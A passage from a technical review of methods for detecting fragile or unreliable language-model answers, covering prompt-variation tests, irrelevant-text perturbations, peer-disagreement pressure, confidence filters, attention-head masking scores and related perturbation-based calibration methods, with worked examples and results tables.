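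The simplest score is the share of versions that produce the most common answer. *Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO* (2026) uses this score over all 24 possible orders of four options. In *Rethinking Hallucinations*, Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026) use the chance that two different versions of the prompt, chosen at random, give the same answer. If eight of ten versions produce one answer and two produce another, the first score is 0.8 and the second is about 0.64. Ganesh and colleagues treat a question as stable if the second score is at least 0.8, which allows one of ten versions to give a different answer.

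An answer can also lose much of its probability without changing. *Confidence Without Cause* (2026) measures the largest such loss. With $x_0$ for the original prompt, $x_j$ for the changed versions and $y$ for the answer, the score is

$$S = \max_j \bigl[\log p(y \mid x_0) - \log p(y \mid x_j)\bigr]$$

The paper sets $y$ to the known right answer and counts a score of 0.5 or more as sensitive, which means that at least one version of the prompt cuts the probability of $y$ by 39% or more. A filter doesn't have the right answer, but it could set $y$ to the model's original answer. If the probability of that answer falls from 0.95 to 0.55, the score is about 0.55, so the answer counts as sensitive even though it is still the most likely one.

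Sampling can make an answer seem to depend on the prompt's wording when it doesn't. If a model gives one answer 80% of the time and another 20% under every wording, answers to two different wordings will disagree 32% of the time, as often as two answers to the same wording. One solution is to compare only greedy answers. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026), which measures how option order affects a model's stated confidence, instead draws five samples in each of four orders and subtracts the variation that sampling alone would produce.

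Rewording a question can also accidentally change its meaning. In one example from *Improving Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Systems with Group Similarity Rewards* (2025), a model paraphrased "What nationality was Person X?" as a question about ethnic background. On one dataset, accuracy fell from 37.0% on the original questions to 27.4% on paraphrases that a model wrote without seeing the known answers. Showing the model those answers largely solved the problem, but they aren't available when a filter is in ordinary use.

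Disagreement may also mean that the original question had more than one reasonable reading. *Detect Before You Disambiguate* (2026) uses disagreement between rewrites to look for such questions, but finds that the model's answers also change on many questions that people judged unambiguous.

### Steady accuracy can hide changed answers

A model's accuracy can stay nearly constant across prompts while many of its individual answers change. Ganesh and colleagues tested 16 models on multiple-choice questions with different prompt structures. On Med-HALT, a set of medical questions, GPT-NeoX-20B's accuracy stayed within about half a percentage point of 29%, but its answer changed with the prompt on 52% of the questions. The 52% includes any question on which even one prompt gave a different answer, so it tends to rise with the number of prompts.

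On TruthfulQA, a dataset of popular misconceptions, the same model was right only 20% of the time, but its choice varied with the prompt on just 23% of the questions. It must therefore have given the same wrong answer under every prompt on at least 57% of the questions. A prompt test would miss most of the model's errors on this dataset.

Small spelling changes have a similar effect on newer models. In *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions*, Yu, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested six open models of 4 to 32 billion parameters on French questions with missing apostrophes, missing accents or typing errors. The heavier edits changed about 5% of the words for apostrophes and 10% for accents and typing errors. Accuracy fell by only 0.63 to 1.79 percentage points. Calibration error changed by less than one point, and in one model it fell.

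Individual answers could still depend on a single accent. In one example, Qwen3-14B had to divide 30,000 by 10 and then by 10 again. It chose the right answer, 300, when two words in the question were missing their accents, but chose a wrong option when a third accent was also missing.

Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, tested eight recent models, most of them commercial, by placing about 10,000 tokens of random pseudo-words before each question. The added text was unrelated to the question and contained almost no recognizable words. They sampled 20 answers to each question without the added text and 20 with it, two for each of ten different strings of pseudo-words.

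Let $\Delta_i$ be the change in the chance of a right answer to question $i$. The change in overall accuracy is the average of $\Delta_i$, in which gains and losses cancel out. Zhang and colleagues therefore also report instability, the average size of the change regardless of direction:

$$I = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} |\Delta_i|$$

Suppose the chance of a right answer falls from 90% to 10% on one question, rises from 10% to 90% on another and stays the same on eight more. Overall accuracy doesn't change, but instability is 16%. Another measure, the average fall among the worst-affected tenth of questions, is 80 percentage points.

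Both of these measures would be above zero even if the pseudo-words had no effect, because 20 samples give only a rough estimate of each probability. Zhang and colleagues estimated this noise from the samples without pseudo-words and subtracted it. The table shows the corrected results, in percentage points, for six of the models on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU.

| Model | Accuracy without added text | Change in accuracy | Instability | Average fall in the worst tenth |
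|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80.2 | +0.3 | 2.4 | 10.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.2 | −2.1 | 4.6 | 26.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.0 | 0.0 | 4.3 | 19.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 79.0 | +0.2 | 4.8 | 15.9 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 74.9 | −3.6 | 8.3 | 47.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 81.7 | +2.3 | 5.9 | 17.6 |

An instability of 4.6% could mean that 4.6% of the answers changed completely from right to wrong or the reverse, or that a larger share became somewhat more or less reliable. In practice, the tenth of questions that improved most and the tenth that worsened most accounted for 88.3% of the change.

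Adding pseudo-words to the prompt made some of GPT-5.4's answers worse. For example, it correctly said that Liverpool came second in its 2018–19 Champions League group, but named Napoli when the pseudo-words were added. The pseudo-words also corrected a wrong answer. When asked which of several vowels lacks a vertical line of symmetry, GPT-5.4 first chose Z, but correctly chose E with the pseudo-words in the prompt.

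Adding as few as ten tokens of pseudo-words to the prompt made some answers unstable. Web pages, random real words and unrelated earlier questions did too, but the sets of questions they affected only partly overlapped. On MMLU-Pro, the changes caused by different kinds of text had an average correlation of 0.37. A test that uses only one kind of irrelevant text will therefore miss some answers that another kind would change.

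Reasoning reduced the problem but did not remove it. When Zhang and colleagues told GPT-4.1 to think step by step, its instability on MMLU-Pro fell from 4.3% to 1.3%, and the average drop in the worst tenth shrank from 19.7 to 6.4 points. Post-training made the problem worse in the open models they examined. The chat version of Gemma 4 12B was far more accurate on MMLU than the base version (78.5% against 58.5%), but its worst tenth dropped by 40.7 points on average, compared with 24.5 for the base version.

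### Confident answers can flip too

If only low-confidence answers flipped, a prompt test would add little to a confidence filter. Zhang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.66 between a model's uncertainty about a question and how much its accuracy changed, but this figure is inflated because they measured both with the same samples. With separate samples, the correlation fell to 0.21. The true link may be stronger, because measurement noise would probably have limited even a perfect relationship to a correlation of about 0.43.

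Uncertainty did not predict whether a change would help or hurt. Zhang and colleagues calculated it from how often the 20 samples were right, so it differs from the score a confidence filter uses. They don't report how often answers above a given confidence flip.

*Maya a1* (2026) does report this, though for an unusual type of model, Laya, which chooses between options without writing text one token at a time. The researchers asked it 951 questions with the options in several orders and divided the questions into thirds by its average confidence.

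| Model | Least confident third | Middle third | Most confident third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laya | 53.9% | 15.8% | 7.6% |

High confidence made a flip much less likely, but the answer still changed with the order for 2.6% of the questions in the most confident fifth. Confidence here is an average over all the orders, whereas an ordinary filter uses the confidence from only one, so flips may be more common among the answers that such a filter rates as confident.

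Maya-v1, a version of the model with further training, placed 80% of the questions in the same top confidence band, and only 0.7% of those flipped. Changing the prompt would therefore expose few errors in that band. Maya-v1 was right 86.3% of the time, so most of its wrong answers must have stayed the same when the prompt changed.

### What five prompts show about small models

*What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (Karmakar and Chatterjee, 2026) tested 15 open models of 1 to 8 billion parameters with five prompt variants. The variants were a plain request, a prompt with the instructions before the question, one with three worked examples, one without the explicit instruction, and one with a different output format. Each model answered the same 500 examples from each of five datasets under every variant.

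Karmakar and Chatterjee calculated a spread for each of ten chat models, defined as its highest accuracy across prompt variants minus its lowest, excluding the variant that changed the output format. On SST-2, where the task is to classify film reviews as positive or negative, the spread was 2.8 percentage points for Qwen2.5-3B, 8.4 for Phi-4-mini and 50.0 for Mistral-7B. Larger models did not reliably have smaller spreads, as the correlation between size and spread ranged from −0.24 to 0.47 across the datasets.

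The spread in accuracy sets a lower limit on how many answers changed. If accuracy differs by 8.4 percentage points between the best and worst prompts, at least 8.4% of the examples must have switched between right and wrong. More may have changed, because flips in opposite directions offset each other in the accuracy score.

Some apparent flips come from the program that extracts the answers. With the fifth variant, which had the models reason before answering, measured accuracy on ARC-Challenge fell by 72–88% because the program looked for the answer at the start of the output and found words such as "Let" or "First". Extracting the final answer correctly recovered nearly all of the loss.

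A similar fault may explain the largest spread in the audit, 91.6 points for a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model on SST-2. Its accuracy on at least one prompt must have been 8.4% or lower. Guessing between two options gives about 50%, so the program probably failed to find many of the model's answers. A prompt test that ignores such failures would label good answers as fragile.

Calibration also depended on how it was measured. A model can assign some probability to tokens that aren't valid answers, such as a space or the beginning of a sentence. Karmakar and Chatterjee therefore measured confidence in two ways: as the raw probability of the chosen answer, and as that answer's share of the total probability given to valid answers. Across 125 combinations of model, dataset and prompt, the resulting calibration errors differed by an average of 0.149. The largest difference was for Mistral-7B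 on SST-2 with the changed output format, where the error was 0.891 using raw probability and 0.066 using the share.

Stated confidence was less useful on hard questions. On MMLU-Pro, which has up to ten options per question, five chat models were right 16–29% of the time, but their stated confidence was 60–78 percentage points higher than their accuracy. It was also 25–60 points higher than their token probabilities. A change in wording could also stop a model from stating a readable number. Mistral-7B gave a readable number in 0.2% of its replies to the plain SST-2 prompt.

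### When the added text is false evidence

Random pseudo-words give a model no reason to change its answer, but a statement that other people disagree might give it one. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.95 and the only alternative 0.05, or odds of 19 to 1. The prompt is then changed to include reports that three independent respondents, each right 80% of the time, chose the alternative. Each report divides the odds by four, so the odds become 19 to 64 and the probability of the right answer should fall to 0.23. If the reports are false, the model ends up wrong, but changing its answer was reasonable. Misleading passages in grounded question answering raise the same issue.

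In *Illusions of Confidence?*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) selected 995 questions that Qwen3-30B had answered correctly in all 30 samples. When they told the model that several other AI agents had all confidently given the same plausible but wrong answer, its accuracy fell from 100% to 33.8%.

So a model that gives the same right answer in every sample may still change it when contradicted. The result is only weak evidence of how often the model would change its answer for no good reason, because disagreement from a unanimous group is a fairly good reason to change it.

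Xu and colleagues suggest that an answer is more likely to survive if the model also knows related facts. In one example, the model correctly names Marcelo Viana as the Brazilian vice-president of the International Mathematical Union in 2012. A model that also knows about Viana's career should be less likely to confuse him with a colleague. Their **neighbour-consistency score** measures this:

$$S_{\text{NCB}} = \hat{p}(q^*)\prod_{i=1}^{m}\hat{p}(q_i)^{1/m}$$

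Here $\hat{p}(q)$ is the share of samples in which the model answers question $q$ correctly, $q^*$ is the original question, and $q_1$ to $q_m$ are questions about related facts. Each original question had about eight related questions, either yes/no or multiple-choice. The product is the geometric mean of the model's success rates on the related questions. If the model always answers the original question correctly and answers four related questions correctly 100%, 100%, 90% and 50% of the time, its score is $0.45^{1/4}$, or 0.82. If it always fails on one related question, its score is zero.

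For each of four models, Xu and colleagues took the questions it had answered correctly in every sample and compared the highest-scoring 35% with the lowest-scoring 35%. In the peer tests, other agents either gave a wrong answer or discussed true facts about the person or thing named in that answer. In the source tests, similar material came from sources such as a blog or an academic paper. The table shows the percentage fall in accuracy after one such item.

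| Model | Peer tests, high scorers | Peer tests, low scorers | Source tests, high scorers | Source tests, low scorers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 16.0% | 25.7% | 12.8% | 20.5% |
| Qwen3-30B | 17.6% | 28.8% | 14.6% | 24.3% |
| Qwen3-30B Thinking | 11.3% | 22.6% | 12.3% | 22.1% |
| OLMo 2 32B | 18.7% | 28.3% | 11.8% | 19.3% |

The high scorers lost less accuracy in every case, but they still lost 11–19%. The accuracy figures leave out refusals, which were more common among the low scorers in Qwen3-30B Thinking. Giving the model a second turn to reconsider its answer usually reduced the loss, for example from 28.8% to 16.0% among Qwen3-30B's low scorers in the peer tests. Having the model reason before answering helped less reliably and increased the loss in some models.

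Familiarity may explain part of the gap between high and low scorers. Xu and colleagues had another model rate how well known each fact was from 1 to 10, and the median was about 7 for high scorers and 4 for low scorers. A filter also can't calculate the score for a new question, because that requires the right answers to the question and all the related ones.

Every answer in the experiment was right to begin with, which is the most important limit for a filter. A filter that discarded each of the 995 answers that changed under pressure would have lost about two thirds of the set and removed no errors.

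### Fragility and error are different properties

An answer can be right or wrong, and it can also be stable or fragile. The table gives an example of each combination and shows what happens if a filter discards fragile answers.

| | Stable | Fragile |
|---|---|---|
| **Right** | A model names Paris as the capital of France however the question is worded. The filter keeps the answer. | GPT-5.4 answers "Liverpool", but "Napoli" after reading pseudo-words. The filter discards a right answer. |
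| **Wrong** | Llama 3 8B Instruct keeps choosing tetracycline, which carries known risks in pregnancy, for a pregnant patient, whatever the order of the options. The filter keeps the error. | The base version of Llama 3 8B makes the same error, but chooses other drugs when the options change places. The filter discards the error. |

The example of the two Llama models comes from Ganesh and colleagues. A benchmark in which each question is asked once would not distinguish between the two models' errors. A confidence filter may keep or discard an answer of any of the four kinds. Adding a fragility check also removes the fragile answers that pass the filter, whether they are right or wrong.

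*When Models Hesitate*, a student workshop paper by Arana, Carandang and colleagues (2026), gives counts for all four combinations. They measured instability by disagreement between repeated samples, without changing the prompt, but their results show how the trade-off works. They gave 130 prompts to GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, and drew five samples for each. They used the answer that most samples gave, and called it stable if all five agreed.

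| | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|
| **Right** | 381 | 38 |
| **Wrong** | 40 | 61 |

The error rate was 19.4% across all answers, 9.5% among the stable ones and 61.6% among the unstable ones. Keeping only the stable answers, which made up 81% of the total, removed 61 of the 101 errors but also 38 right answers.

The AUROC of this measure ranged from 0.643 for GPT-4o to 0.799 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. It was 0.656 on multiple-choice questions and 0.680 on mathematics problems, but 0.963 on prompts with a strict format, such as a request for a list with exactly three items. For the strict-format prompts, Arana and colleagues checked whether each answer met the requirement and measured how much the results of that check agreed, rather than comparing the texts of the answers. The 0.963 is less impressive than it looks because the check alone is enough to identify the wrong answers.

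### What a correlation with error allows

If fragile answers are wrong more often than stable ones, discarding the fragile ones will usually lower the error rate. But a particular fragile answer may still be right, and a stable one may be wrong. Ganesh and colleagues found that existing methods for detecting false answers mainly detect inconsistent ones, so they miss errors that a model repeats under every prompt.

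A correlation over all answers may also disappear among the confident ones. Suppose a model gives 500 answers with low confidence and 500 with high confidence, and that fragility has no connection with error within either group:

| Group | Share wrong | Share fragile | Fragile and wrong | Stable and wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low confidence | 50% | 60% | 150 of 300 | 100 of 200 |
| High confidence | 4% | 5% | 1 of 25 | 19 of 475 |
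| All answers | 27% | 32.5% | 151 of 325 | 119 of 675 |

Across all 1,000 answers, 46% of the fragile ones are wrong, compared with 18% of the stable ones. But if a confidence filter keeps only the high-confidence answers, a fragility check doesn't help find the remaining errors, because 4% of those answers are wrong whether they are fragile or stable. To show that a prompt test adds information beyond confidence, researchers need to compare fragile and stable answers that have similar confidence.

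Even a test that adds information can flag more right answers than wrong ones when errors are rare. Suppose 1,000 answers pass a strict confidence filter and 50 of them are wrong. A prompt test flags half of the wrong answers and 10% of the right ones. Discarding everything it flags removes 25 wrong answers and 95 right ones. The error rate falls from 5% to 2.8%, but about four out of five discarded answers were right.

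Whether discarding the flagged answers is worthwhile depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. Plaut and colleagues gave 1 point for a right answer and subtracted $c$ points for a wrong one. Under that scoring, discarding the flagged answers saves $25c$ points and gives up 95, so it raises the score only if $c$ is more than 3.8. For the unstable answers that Arana and colleagues found, the threshold is 38/61, or about 0.6, because most of those answers were wrong.

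A system can also ask the model again instead of discarding the answer. *Detect Before You Disambiguate* shows the model the versions of the question and the answer it gave to each, then asks it to settle on one answer. This improved accuracy even on questions that people had judged unambiguous. Asking again can recover some fragile right answers, but it can't correct stable errors, because the system asks again only when the model's answers disagree.

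## Disabling attention heads to measure fragility

Head masking switches off some of a model's attention heads while the model rescores an answer it has already generated. Unlike a prompt test, it leaves the prompt unchanged.

For each token, an attention head assigns a weight to every earlier token, combines information from them according to those weights, and passes the result on. In a bAbI story about Mary, for example, a head might carry "garden" from the sentence about her last move to where the answer begins. Each layer of the models that Kim and colleagues tested has 32 heads, and several may carry much the same information. They cite earlier studies in which removing up to a quarter of the heads in a layer did little damage but removing more caused a sharp collapse, as well as evidence that some behaviours depend on a single head. A well-supported answer should therefore survive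 the loss of a few heads, while a fragile one may not.

### From one answer to forty predictions

Kim and colleagues published the method in August 2026. For Qwen3-4B, which has 36 layers, it works like this:

1. The model writes its answer in the usual way, taking the most likely token each time. The answer then stays fixed.
2. The program runs the prompt and the answer through the first 22 layers once and stores the result.
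3. In the 23rd layer, it switches off each head with probability 0.15, independently of the others, by setting the head's output to zero. This random choice of heads is called a mask. The remaining layers then produce a new set of next-token probabilities at every position in the answer.
4. The program repeats step 3 with new masks until it has 40 sets of probabilities.
5. At each position, it measures how far the 40 sets disagree. It then averages the result over the answer.

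Because the answer is fixed, the model can score all its tokens in one pass, whereas sampling a new answer means generating it token by token. But the masked model cannot continue with a different answer. If a mask makes "Napoleon" the most likely first word where the original answer begins with "Wellington", the model still predicts the next word from "Wellington". The method therefore detects disagreement at single positions and can miss how a whole answer would have changed.

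Masking a head removes its contribution but does not change the attention patterns of the other heads in that layer. Kim and colleagues do not scale up the remaining heads to compensate. Most masks remove between two and eight heads, so some of the disagreement may come from how many heads a mask removes rather than which ones.

### Measuring the disagreement

Let $p_t^{(s)}$ be the probabilities at position $t$ under mask $s$, let $\bar{p}_t$ be their average over the 40 masks, and let $H$ be entropy. The disagreement is

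$$\text{MI}_t = H(\bar{p}_t) - \frac{1}{40}\sum_{s=1}^{40} H\bigl(p_t^{(s)}\bigr)$$

The first term is the entropy of the averaged prediction, and the second is the average entropy of the separate predictions. They are equal when all the masks give the same probabilities; otherwise the first is larger. The difference is the mutual information between the mask and the next token, which is how much you would learn about the token, on average, by finding out which mask was used.

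In one bAbI error that Kim and colleagues describe, the model confidently answered "bedroom" when the right answer was "garden". It repeated the error under most masks but answered "garden" under a minority of them. The table applies the formula to such a case, using invented probabilities and assuming that these two words are the only candidates.

| | 36 masks give "bedroom" 0.98, four give it 0.18 | All 40 masks give "bedroom" 0.90 |
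|---|---|---|
| Average probability of "bedroom" | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Entropy of the average (nats) | 0.325 | 0.325 |
| Average of the entropies (nats) | 0.135 | 0.325 |
| Disagreement (nats) | 0.190 | 0 |

The average prediction is the same in both cases, so we can't distinguish them by its entropy. In the first case, the unmasked model would probably give "bedroom" a probability of about 0.98, enough to pass a threshold of 0.95, although one mask in ten changes the answer. In the second, the model is less confident, but its uncertainty doesn't depend on which heads are disabled.

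A real vocabulary has more than 150,000 tokens, so the program keeps the 64 most likely tokens from each pass and groups the rest together. At the positions where the passes differ most, the top 64 tokens hold over 95% of the probability on CoQA, SQuAD and bAbI, but only 77% on TriviaQA, where the probability is spread over many more possible answers.

### Similar words, long answers and sampled answers

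Masks may disagree about wording without disagreeing about meaning, for example by switching between "sleep" and "sleeping". Kim and colleagues therefore reduce the score when the competing words are similar. For a pair of masks, imagine drawing one token from each prediction. The agreement $A_t$ is the expected similarity of the two tokens, averaged over all pairs of masks. Identical tokens have a similarity of 1. For different tokens, the similarity comes from the angle between the vectors that the model uses to score them, and ranges from 0 to 1. The weighted score is

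$$u_t = \text{MI}_t\,(1 - A_t)$$

In the first case above, if "bedroom" and "garden" have a similarity of 0, $A_t$ is 0.82 and the score drops from 0.190 to 0.035. If two other words had the same probabilities but a similarity of 0.8, $A_t$ would be 0.96 and the score would be 0.007.

The weighting also mixes ordinary uncertainty into the fragility score. $A_t$ depends almost entirely on the average prediction, so it is 0.82 in the second case too, where all the masks agree exactly. The factor $1 - A_t$ is larger when that average is spread over dissimilar words, so the weighted score gives more weight to disagreement where the average prediction is less certain.

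An answer's score is the average of $u_t$ over its tokens. Averaging stops long answers from scoring higher just because they are long, but it can hide a single fragile word. A token that scores 0.035 gives a one-token answer a score of 0.035, but gives an eighteen-token answer a score of only about 0.002 if the other tokens score zero.

Kim and colleagues call the unweighted score ASMI, for attention-subnetwork mutual information, and the weighted one Sem-ASMI. A third version, Adapt-ASMI, adjusts the discount using ten sampled answers. It measures their diversity, $d$, as 1 minus the average similarity of the model's internal representations of them, and replaces $A_t$ with $\alpha A_t$, where

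$$\alpha = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-10(0.3 - d)}}$$

If the sampled answers are near-paraphrases ($d = 0.1$), $\alpha$ is 0.88 and most of the discount applies, so the score in the "bedroom" example would be 0.053. If the answers differ widely ($d = 0.5$), $\alpha$ is 0.12 and the discount almost disappears, so the score would be 0.171. The discount shrinks because there may be a real difference between similar-looking words when the model's answers vary a lot. A drawback of Adapt-ASMI is that it needs several sampled answers, while the other two versions need only one.

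### Choosing the masking rate, the passes and the layer

If no mask ever removes a particular head, the score cannot show whether the answer depends on it. The chance that a given head stays on through $S$ passes is $0.85^S$. With 32 heads, the chance that at least one of them always stays on is at most $32 \times 0.85^S$. Kim and colleagues require this to be no more than 5%, which gives

$$S \geq \frac{\ln(32/0.05)}{-\ln 0.85} = 39.8$$

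Forty passes are therefore enough for a 95% chance of switching off every head at least once. At a masking rate of 10%, it would take 62.

A higher masking rate would require fewer passes but damage the model more. Kim and colleagues require 95% of passes to disable no more than eight heads, a quarter of the layer. At 15%, a pass disables 4.8 heads on average and more than eight about 4% of the time. At 20%, 29 passes would cover every head, but about 17% of them would disable more than eight. A model with 64 heads per layer would need 45 passes at the 15% rate.

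Disabling every head at least once does not make the score precise, because each head is off in only about six of the 40 passes. It also gives little information about heads that can substitute for each other. If either of two heads is enough to produce the answer, the model's dependence on them shows only when a mask disables both, and a given pair is off together in about one of the 40 passes. Covering every pair would take about 410 passes.

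The score is still fairly repeatable. Kim and colleagues rescored 500 CoQA answers with five separate sets of 40 masks, and the rankings had an average correlation of 0.98. When they redrew the samples for semantic entropy five times, the correlation was 0.94.

To decide which layer to mask, the researchers tried layers at 60, 70, 80 and 90% of the model's depth and chose 60% because it gave the best average ranking of right and wrong answers. The choice held up when they repeated it on random halves of the data, but it relied on labelled answers from the same four datasets. Masking the wrong layer can make the ranking much worse. For Qwen3-8B on bAbI, the prediction rejection ratio of the unweighted score was 0.80 at 60% depth, 0.48 at 80% and 0.76 at 90%. The researchers suggest that bAbI is especially sensitive to the choice of layer because its answers are single words, so there are no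 other tokens to average over.

The tests covered only base models with 32 heads per layer, because instruction tuning changes what individual heads do. Chat models may need different settings.

### Time and computation

Storing the output of the lower layers cuts computation by more than half. In Qwen3-4B, the program computes 22 layers once and 14 layers forty times, for a total of 582 layer computations. An ordinary scoring pass takes 36, so the method needs about 16 times as much computation. Without the stored output, it would need 40 times as much.

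Running time increases much less, because a graphics processor can run the 40 masked passes together. Kim and colleagues timed 200 questions per dataset on part of an Nvidia H100 processor. The figures are median seconds per question.

| | CoQA | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the answer | 4.14 | 0.75 |
| Writing the answer and computing Sem-ASMI | 6.35 | 2.48 |
| Writing the answer and computing semantic entropy from ten samples | 8.73 | 2.16 |
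| Writing the answer and computing Adapt-ASMI | 10.77 | 3.76 |

Sem-ASMI took 27% less time than semantic entropy on CoQA but 15% more on SQuAD, which Kim and colleagues attribute to CoQA's longer prompts. The saving also depends on running the masked passes together. On CoQA, they take 2.21 seconds together but 5.17 seconds one after another, which raises the total to about 9.3 seconds, longer than semantic entropy takes. Head masking is fast only compared with sampling, since sequence probability adds almost no time to generating the answer.

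### Testing whether particular heads matter

A high score should mean that the prediction depends on particular heads. Kim and colleagues tested this on Qwen3-4B with the first 500 questions from each dataset. They used 300 masks per question to get more precise estimates for individual heads. For each token, they measured how far each masked prediction was from the average prediction. They called a head critical if this distance tended to be larger when the head was off than when it was on.

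They then took the 200 tokens with the most disagreement and the 200 with the least, measured before any discount for similar words. For each token, they switched off its most critical heads and checked whether the most likely token changed. The table shows how often it changed for the high-disagreement tokens.

| Critical heads switched off | CoQA | SQuAD | bAbI | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
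| 1 | 16% | 14% | 25% | 22% |
| 2 | 33% | 19% | 32% | 35% |
| 4 | 36% | 19% | 41% | 57% |
| 8 | 43% | 25% | 42% | 63% |
| 16 | 43% | 25% | 31% | 61% |

Switching off eight heads changed 25% to 63% of the high-disagreement tokens. Switching off as many as sixteen changed at most 1% of the low-disagreement tokens.

This confirms that removing heads can change the predictions that the score marks as fragile, but the comparison favours the method in two ways. First, Kim and colleagues chose the critical heads because masks that removed them had already shifted the prediction for that token. They do not report the flip rate for eight random heads, which would show how much the choice of heads matters. Second, they don't report matching the two groups of tokens for confidence. On CoQA, disagreement correlated at about 0.9 with ordinary entropy, so the low-disagreement tokens were probably also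 the ones the model was surest about. A prediction with a probability of 0.999 is harder to overturn than one at 0.6, however the model computes it.

The results also suggest that fragile answers tend to depend on several heads rather than one. For tokens with high disagreement, the dependence was spread over the equivalent of nine or ten equally important heads out of 32. Switching off the most critical head left at least 75% of these tokens unchanged.

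The test also doesn't show that the signal is specific to attention. Kim and colleagues say their explanation would fail if disturbing other parts of the same layer to a similar degree gave the same signal, but they report no such experiment. The flip rate was highest on TriviaQA, where the model answers from memory, so fragility exists there too. That rate alone doesn't show whether fragility helps to find errors that confidence misses.

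### Dropout and noise in the attention weights

Head masking resembles Monte Carlo dropout, which Gal and Ghahramani introduced in 2016. Dropout randomly switches off parts of a network at each training step so that the network doesn't rely too heavily on any one part. Developers normally turn it off after training, but Monte Carlo dropout keeps it on, runs the same input several times, and uses the variation between the outputs as a measure of uncertainty.

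Dropout switches off random parts of a network during training, so switching off random parts afterwards produces networks similar to those that occurred in training. Gal and Ghahramani used this to interpret the variation in these networks' outputs as uncertainty about the original network's weights. Kim and colleagues point out that this interpretation does not carry over directly to modern language models, which developers train without dropout. Switching off random parts of such a model creates a network unlike any that occurred in its training.

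*TokUR* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) adds random noise to the model's weights instead of removing parts of the model. The noise goes into the query and key weights in every attention layer, which determine which tokens each head attends to. Head masking does roughly the opposite, since it leaves the heads attending to the same tokens and removes the output of some of them. To limit computation, *TokUR* confines the noise to eight directions in each weight matrix. It draws only two noisy versions of the model per estimate, whereas head masking uses 40 masks, but both methods measure disagreement with the same formula.

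Zhang and colleagues mainly tested TokUR on worked solutions to mathematics problems, using four chat models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. Its AUROCs were high, often well above those of the methods they compared it with, but much of the gain came from summing its token scores instead of averaging, as most of the other methods did. The table gives AUROCs for Llama 3.2 1B on MATH500.

| Score | Added over tokens | Averaged over tokens |
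|---|---|---|
| Log-probability, no noise | 0.794 | 0.554 |
| Entropy of the average prediction | 0.806 | 0.571 |
| Disagreement between noisy versions | 0.797 | 0.616 |
| Length of the solution alone | 0.763 | – |

Longer solutions were more likely to be wrong, so any score that grew with length did well. The sum of the ordinary log-probabilities, which is the log of the sequence probability, came within about a percentage point of the best TokUR score without adding any noise. After averaging removed the effect of length, disagreement beat log-probability on MATH500 but did worse on GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems (0.660 against 0.690).

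Disagreement was more useful for choosing among several solutions to the same problem. Zhang and colleagues sampled 16 solutions from Llama 3.1 8B for each MATH500 problem and chose among them using the averaged scores. Choosing by disagreement gave the right answer 52.4% of the time, compared with 50.9% for log-probability.

If the noise is too weak, the disagreement adds little to ordinary probability, and if it is too strong, the model stops working properly. Zhang and colleagues chose a standard deviation of 0.1 and saw uncertainty rise sharply when it exceeded about 0.2. They acknowledge that their estimates still vary a lot between draws.

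Kim and colleagues compared head masking with 17 methods, but not with Monte Carlo dropout or TokUR, so it is unclear whether masking heads works better than other ways of disturbing a model.

### Perturbing the final representation

Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating LLM Confidence by Probing Perturbed Representation Stability*, left the network intact and changed only its final hidden state, the list of numbers from which the model computes its logits. Their method, CCPS, moves this state in a chosen direction rather than at random. For each token in the answer, it finds the direction that lowers the token's probability fastest and moves the state along it in five equal steps. It then calculates 75 features for the token, such as its original probability, the entropy after each step, and how far the state has to move before another token becomes the most likely.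 A small classifier, trained on answers marked right or wrong, turns these features into a confidence score.

With two candidate tokens, the distance to a flip has a simple formula. If the answer's logit is ahead by $g$, and $w_1$ and $w_2$ are the vectors that the model uses to score the two tokens, then the answer flips after a step of length

$$\epsilon = \frac{g}{\lVert w_1 - w_2 \rVert}$$

A probability of 0.98 corresponds to a logit gap of 3.9, so if the two tokens' vectors are 0.5 apart, the answer flips at a distance of 7.8. That distance is the model's ordinary confidence, rescaled by how far apart the vectors are. The change comes after all the attention layers, so it cannot show whether one head or twenty supported the answer. CCPS therefore measures a different kind of stability from head masking, though both are meant to find answers that are easy to overturn.

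CCPS worked well in most of the tests. Khanmohammadi and colleagues trained the classifiers on a mixture of public datasets, then tested them on MMLU, MMLU-Pro and a version of MMLU without answer options. The table compares the AUROC of CCPS with that of the best other method in each test.

| Model | MMLU, best other | MMLU, CCPS | MMLU-Pro, best other | MMLU-Pro, CCPS | No options, best other | No options, CCPS |
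|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.65 | 0.82 | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.62 | 0.66 |

CCPS was also well calibrated, with an average error of 0.04 to 0.07 on the two multiple-choice sets. It did worst on questions without answer options, where a method that fine-tunes the model to judge its own answers had a higher AUROC for two of the four models.

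The comparison has important gaps. Khanmohammadi and colleagues did not include the plain probability of the chosen letter, which is an obvious baseline and the score that takes the least compute to calculate. Some of the methods they did include performed suspiciously badly. One type of probe, which they tried on three layers, had AUROCs of 0.49 to 0.51 in every test, no better than chance. The probes of Tan and colleagues did much better, even on a dataset they were not trained on.

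It is also unclear how much of CCPS's success comes from the perturbation. Twelve of its 75 features describe the model before any change, and the original entropy was consistently among the most influential features. Training a classifier on those twelve alone would show how much the other 63 add, but Khanmohammadi and colleagues don't report doing this.

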